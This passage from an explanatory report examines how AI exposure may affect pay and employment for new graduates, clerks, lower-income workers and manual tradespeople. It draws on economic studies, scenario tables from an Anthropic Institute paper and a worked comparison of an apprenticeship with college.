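New graduates often start with the easier tasks of a job, such as preparing a first draft or a table for a senior colleague to check. If AI takes over those tasks, the senior colleague may become more valuable while the company hires fewer beginners. This would explain why the payroll and Census results show losses for young workers and new graduates. A degree doesn't protect them much at this stage, because it shows that they have learned the subject but not that they can handle difficult cases.

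A degree may still help later. Cazzaniga, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2024) found in *Exposure to Artificial Intelligence and Occupational Mobility* that college-educated workers in Brazil and Britain, especially young ones, often move from exposed jobs with low complementarity to exposed jobs with high complementarity. But this pattern is historical, and it will continue only if employers keep offering those first jobs. New graduates also can't count on having the savings that make their occupation look resilient in the adaptive capacity index, because the index uses the median worker's savings.

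The arguments that a degree helps are strongest for mid-career professionals. A financial analyst with 15 years of experience is likely to have savings, contacts and responsibility for decisions, and can leave routine calculations to AI. The analyst usually needed a degree to enter the occupation, but much of the advantage comes from what they have learned and saved since.

That advantage depends on AI being unable to do the hardest tasks. If AI could judge investments as well as the analyst, more people could do the rest of the job, and pay would probably fall. The forecast based on historical patents would also be worse for educated workers in that case. Some professionals who had to change occupations could lose much of their pay, because the new employer might not need their specialized knowledge.

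A clerk without a degree has the weakest protection on most of these measures. Clerical jobs have high exposure and low complementarity, and clerks often have low adaptive capacity. The bookkeepers' history suggests that some clerks could still benefit. If AI takes over data entry but not the unusual cases, clerks who can resolve those cases may earn more, though there will probably be fewer of them. If AI resolves the unusual cases too, the remaining work will be open to more people and pay less.

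A degree wouldn't make the clerk's current job less exposed, because graduates and non-graduates in the same occupation do similar work. It could qualify the clerk for other jobs, including ones with higher complementarity. But a degree takes years and costs money, which older workers have less time to earn back. This limits its use as a remedy, because CEA found that older workers are more likely to hold exposed jobs with low performance requirements.

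## Are low-exposure jobs a safe place for workers without a degree?

An office clerk who moves into work that AI can barely do, such as cleaning, cooking or roofing, won't necessarily find a secure job. From 2022 to early 2025, unemployment rose fastest in the least exposed occupations. The work is often hard on the body, and pay can fall if laid-off office workers compete for it or have less money to spend on it.

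Several economic models predict that AI will raise pay in low-exposure jobs. But one widely reported prediction of a blue-collar boom leaves out robots and the drop in spending that layoffs could cause.

### Working conditions

"Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?" finds that less exposed occupations have worse working conditions, even within the same broad job group. Yu sorted the 21 ratings described earlier into three sets: dangerous (eight ratings), dirty (eight) and dull (five, including having little say over one's tasks). Each set counts for a third of the overall score.

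The table shows how much the scores change, in standard deviations, when AI exposure is one standard deviation higher. It compares occupations only with others in the same broad group, such as construction or food preparation.

| Score | Beta score | AIOE |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | −0.350 | −0.528 |
| Dangerous | −0.322 | −0.413 |
| Dirty | −0.307 | −0.425 |
| Dull | −0.243 | −0.478 |

All eight 95 percent confidence intervals are entirely below zero. When occupations are compared across groups as well as within them, the figures are −0.674 and −0.793, so part of the pattern comes from differences between groups such as construction and office work. Giving more weight to occupations with more jobs weakens the link somewhat, to −0.285 and −0.425.

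As described earlier, physical demands such as climbing and kneeling account for most of the link with the beta score. This helps explain the pattern, but workers such as roofers still face those demands every day. The overall score also partly reflects real danger, since it has a rank correlation of 0.57 with a rough measure of deaths per worker across 170 occupations.

The index is an incomplete measure of job quality. It leaves out pay, job security and whether workers find the job meaningful, and it counts outdoor work as a bad condition, though some people prefer working outdoors.

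### Exposed jobs held by lower-income workers

For people with low incomes, a job exposed to AI is often one of the better jobs they can get. In *On-the-Job Exposure to AI Among Lower-Income Workers*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Kneebone and Holmes (2025) studied workers whose household income was below 80 percent of their area's median. They used census data for 2023 and an exposure measure modeled on Pew's.

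More than 6 million of these 48.9 million workers, or about one in eight, were in highly exposed occupations. Half of them had office and administrative support jobs, such as secretary or receptionist. The exposed workers had a median annual income of $28,000, compared with $23,000 for all lower-income workers. The exposed workers also tended to be older and have more schooling, so the type of job probably explains only part of the $5,000 difference.

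Kneebone and Holmes also held discussions with 57 people from employers, colleges, job training organizations and other groups. Some employers had already put off hiring or cut positions because of AI. Participants worried that AI would eliminate office jobs that pay better than most work open to lower-income people. These discussions aren't a representative survey, but they suggest a harm that exposure scores don't measure. A cook who hopes to move into office work could find fewer openings, even if AI never does any of a cook's work.

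### Competition and spending

AI can indirectly affect pay in an unexposed job by leading more people to seek that job, reducing what customers spend, or increasing demand for the work.

Competition from laid-off office workers would probably be strongest in jobs that take little time to learn. A former clerk can start cleaning hotel rooms within days but needs years of training to become an electrician. When unemployed sales and office workers in the United States find a job, 28 percent of the time it is outside management, professional, sales and office work, according to *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). For unemployed managers and professionals, the figure is 10 percent. If AI displaces clerks, many of the people competing for manual and service jobs will therefore be other workers without degrees.

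Layoffs also reduce spending. A family that loses an office salary may eat out less, put off replacing its roof and care for its children at home. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models how this drop in spending could reinforce itself. As companies automate, laid-off workers push wages down. Lower wages make further automation less attractive, but they also leave workers with less to spend. In the model, companies still automate more than is best for them as a group, because each company's layoffs reduce the others' sales.

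An extreme version of this idea drew wide attention in February 2026. According to Quartz, the financial newsletter Citrini Research imagined a memo from June 2028, when AI layoffs had pushed unemployment to 10.2 percent. Futurism's *Feeling Blue* reports that Krishan Guha of the investment firm Evercore ISI called the conditions "extreme and improbable". He expected blue-collar workers to gain somewhat overall, though some would face weaker demand or new competition.

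AI can also increase demand for manual work. If architects and permit offices work faster, builders can start more projects. Data centers also need electricians and roofers, as Axios' *Blue-collar revenge* (2025) points out, although much of that work ends once the centers are built.

A simple supply-and-demand formula shows how these effects combine:

Wage change = (demand shift − supply shift) ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

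The shifts are the percentage changes, at the old wage, in how many workers employers want and how many people want the job. In this invented example, the demand elasticity is 0.5, so employers want 0.5 percent fewer workers when the wage rises by 1 percent. The supply elasticity is 1.5, so the same raise attracts 1.5 percent more people.

About 62 percent of American workers are in management, professional, sales and office jobs. If 5 percent of them moved to other occupations, those occupations would have about 8 percent more workers.

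| Situation | Demand shift | Supply shift | Wage | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers arrive | 0% | +8% | −4% | +2% |
| They arrive and customers spend less | −4% | +8% | −6% | −1% |
| They arrive, but demand grows more | +12% | +8% | +2% | +11% |
| Demand grows, and a license keeps most of them out | +12% | +2% | +5% | +9.5% |

Wages rise only if demand grows by more than the supply of workers. The elasticities determine the size of the wage change, but not its direction. If both were half as large, as they might be over a year or two, every wage change would double. In the first row, employment grows even though pay falls, so job growth alone wouldn't mean workers were better off.

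### Do workers with little exposure miss the gains?

AI doesn't directly help a cleaner finish more rooms in an hour, but the cleaner's pay can still rise if AI makes other people richer and they want more cleaning, or if fewer people are willing to clean for a living. Most evidence on how large these gains could be comes from economic models.

In *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, Carpena and Galle (2026) model wages as depending on how easily AI can replace workers, how much demand grows when output gets cheaper, and how easily workers can change occupations. According to RFBerlin's research summary, *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?*, LLMs would raise total real income by 8.7 percent and increase real wages in every occupation. High school dropouts would gain about 9.3 percent, slightly more than average. The share of workers in mechanical and transport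 jobs would grow by almost 1.5 percent.

When workers can change occupations easily, the gains are more equal, which helps displaced office workers but reduces the gains of people already in manual jobs. The size of the predicted gains is uncertain because Carpena and Galle took the results of an experiment with management consultants and scaled them to other occupations according to each occupation's AI exposure. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption.

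Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, add another effect, simplification, in which AI makes a task easy enough for less skilled people to do. In their middle scenario, average wages eventually rise by 28 percent, and the lowest paid gain the most. Total pay rises by about 50 percent both in construction and in building cleaning and maintenance.

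In building cleaning and maintenance, average wages rise while employment falls, probably because some people who would have become cleaners now qualify for other jobs. They add to the competition for jobs AI has made easier to enter, rather than office workers adding to the competition for cleaning jobs. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) also models this increased competition in jobs that become easier to enter.

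These gains depend on workers being able to start using AI at little cost. When Althoff and Reichardt include the time, training and reorganization that AI requires, the average wage gain drops from 28 percent to 0.3 percent. Using education as a stand-in for learning ability, they estimate that these costs amount to 28 percent of output for the quarter of workers with the lowest learning ability and 22 percent for the quarter with the highest. The costs may fall as AI gets easier to use, but for now they are a serious reason to doubt that workers with little schooling will see large gains.

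The model also predicts moves between broad groups of jobs better than moves between specific jobs. The correlation between predicted and actual moves is 0.56 across 22 broad groups, but only 0.20 across more detailed occupations. The model is therefore a weak guide to the future pay of a single occupation such as roofing.

### The blue-collar boom in Anthropic's scenarios

The most optimistic reading of recent research comes from the Anthropic Institute paper. *The Blue-Collar Boom Inside Anthropic's AI Model* (Welborn, 2026) asks whether AI might bring a "blue-collar renaissance". The Anthropic Institute paper presents three scenarios for 2030 without giving their probabilities. Its co-author Peter McCrory calls them "not predetermined" in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

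Korinek and colleagues divide workers into those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), whose tasks AI can affect, and those in all other occupations, including construction, cleaning, cooking and driving, whose tasks it can't. The figures below compare each scenario with an economy without AI, except for the unemployment rate and AI's share of tasks.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
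|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks AI performs | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Wages rise in the unexposed group because a larger economy needs more of its work while few office workers can switch to it. In the model, employers' demand for unexposed workers changes roughly as follows:

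Employment change = GDP change − 0.5 × wage change

In the substantial scenario, the group would have about 5 percent more workers than without AI (8.3 − 0.5 × 5.9). If GDP were unchanged, each additional 1 percent of workers would lower the group's wages by about 2 percent.

Much of the boom therefore depends on displaced office workers having trouble changing occupations. If they could switch freely in the substantial scenario, everyone in the model would earn the same wage, and the 5.9 percent gain over wages without AI would shrink to 1.9 percent.

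The extreme scenario is even more sensitive to assumptions. Wages in unexposed jobs rise by 21 to 70 percent, depending on how quickly pay in cognitive jobs adjusts. Total labor income is almost the same as without AI, and nearly all of the extra income goes to owners of capital. Demand for cooks and roofers would then depend heavily on how those owners spend or invest that income. The model leaves out any slump in demand caused by layoffs, even though nearly 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed in this scenario.

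The model also assumes no rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. It gives workers who switch groups the new group's full wage at once, though many would start at the bottom of the pay range. On the other hand, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* notes that the model leaves out the extra demand from building data centers, which would help workers in low-exposure jobs. Some reviewers also doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all.

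The model's two groups don't divide workers by whether they have a degree. The cognitive group includes office clerks, cashiers and retail salespeople, so the model predicts weaker pay for many people with only a high school diploma. Nurses are in it too, although Anthropic names nursing among the less exposed jobs that office workers may move to. Because the model assigns everyone in a group the same wage, it can't show whether electricians would gain more than dishwashers.

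### A trade instead of college

These results give some support to the advice to learn a trade instead of going to college, but mostly for trades that take time to enter. According to BLS, median pay in May 2024 was about $62,000 for electricians and $51,000 for roofers, compared with about $50,000 for all workers. Electricians usually complete an apprenticeship of four or five years, and most states require a license. Roofers can start with much less training, so their pay would fall more if many people entered the trade.

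Apprentices earn money while they learn, which gives them a head start. Suppose an apprentice earns $40,000 a year for four years and $60,000 a year after that. A student pays $15,000 a year for college, earns nothing for four years and then makes $80,000 a year. At 22, the graduate is $220,000 behind. If we ignore taxes, interest and raises, the graduate catches up after 11 years, at 33. If AI cuts the graduate's pay advantage from $20,000 to $10,000 a year, the graduate doesn't catch up until 44.

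This comparison assumes that both people find steady work and that the trade keeps its value. An 18-year-old who starts a trade in 2026 may work until about 2073. Someone who begins a four- or five-year apprenticeship this fall will finish it in 2030 or 2031, after the period the Anthropic scenarios cover. Under even the slowest of the earlier estimates, robots become cheaper than people for a tenth of job tasks within that person's career.

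Bryan Seegmiller, a co-author of the historical patent study, also advises caution about switching to less exposed work. The study predicts that blue-collar jobs will make up a larger share of employment, but Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* explains that their share can grow even if their number doesn't, because office jobs disappear faster.

Which trade or degree a worker chooses matters too. General repair work is harder for robots than packing or driving. Among college majors, Althoff and Reichardt predict that engineering and architecture will gain value compared with law and philosophy, but by a few percentage points at most. Dental hygiene and nursing combine formal schooling with work that people still do by hand, so someone worried about AI doesn't have to choose between a trade and a desk job.
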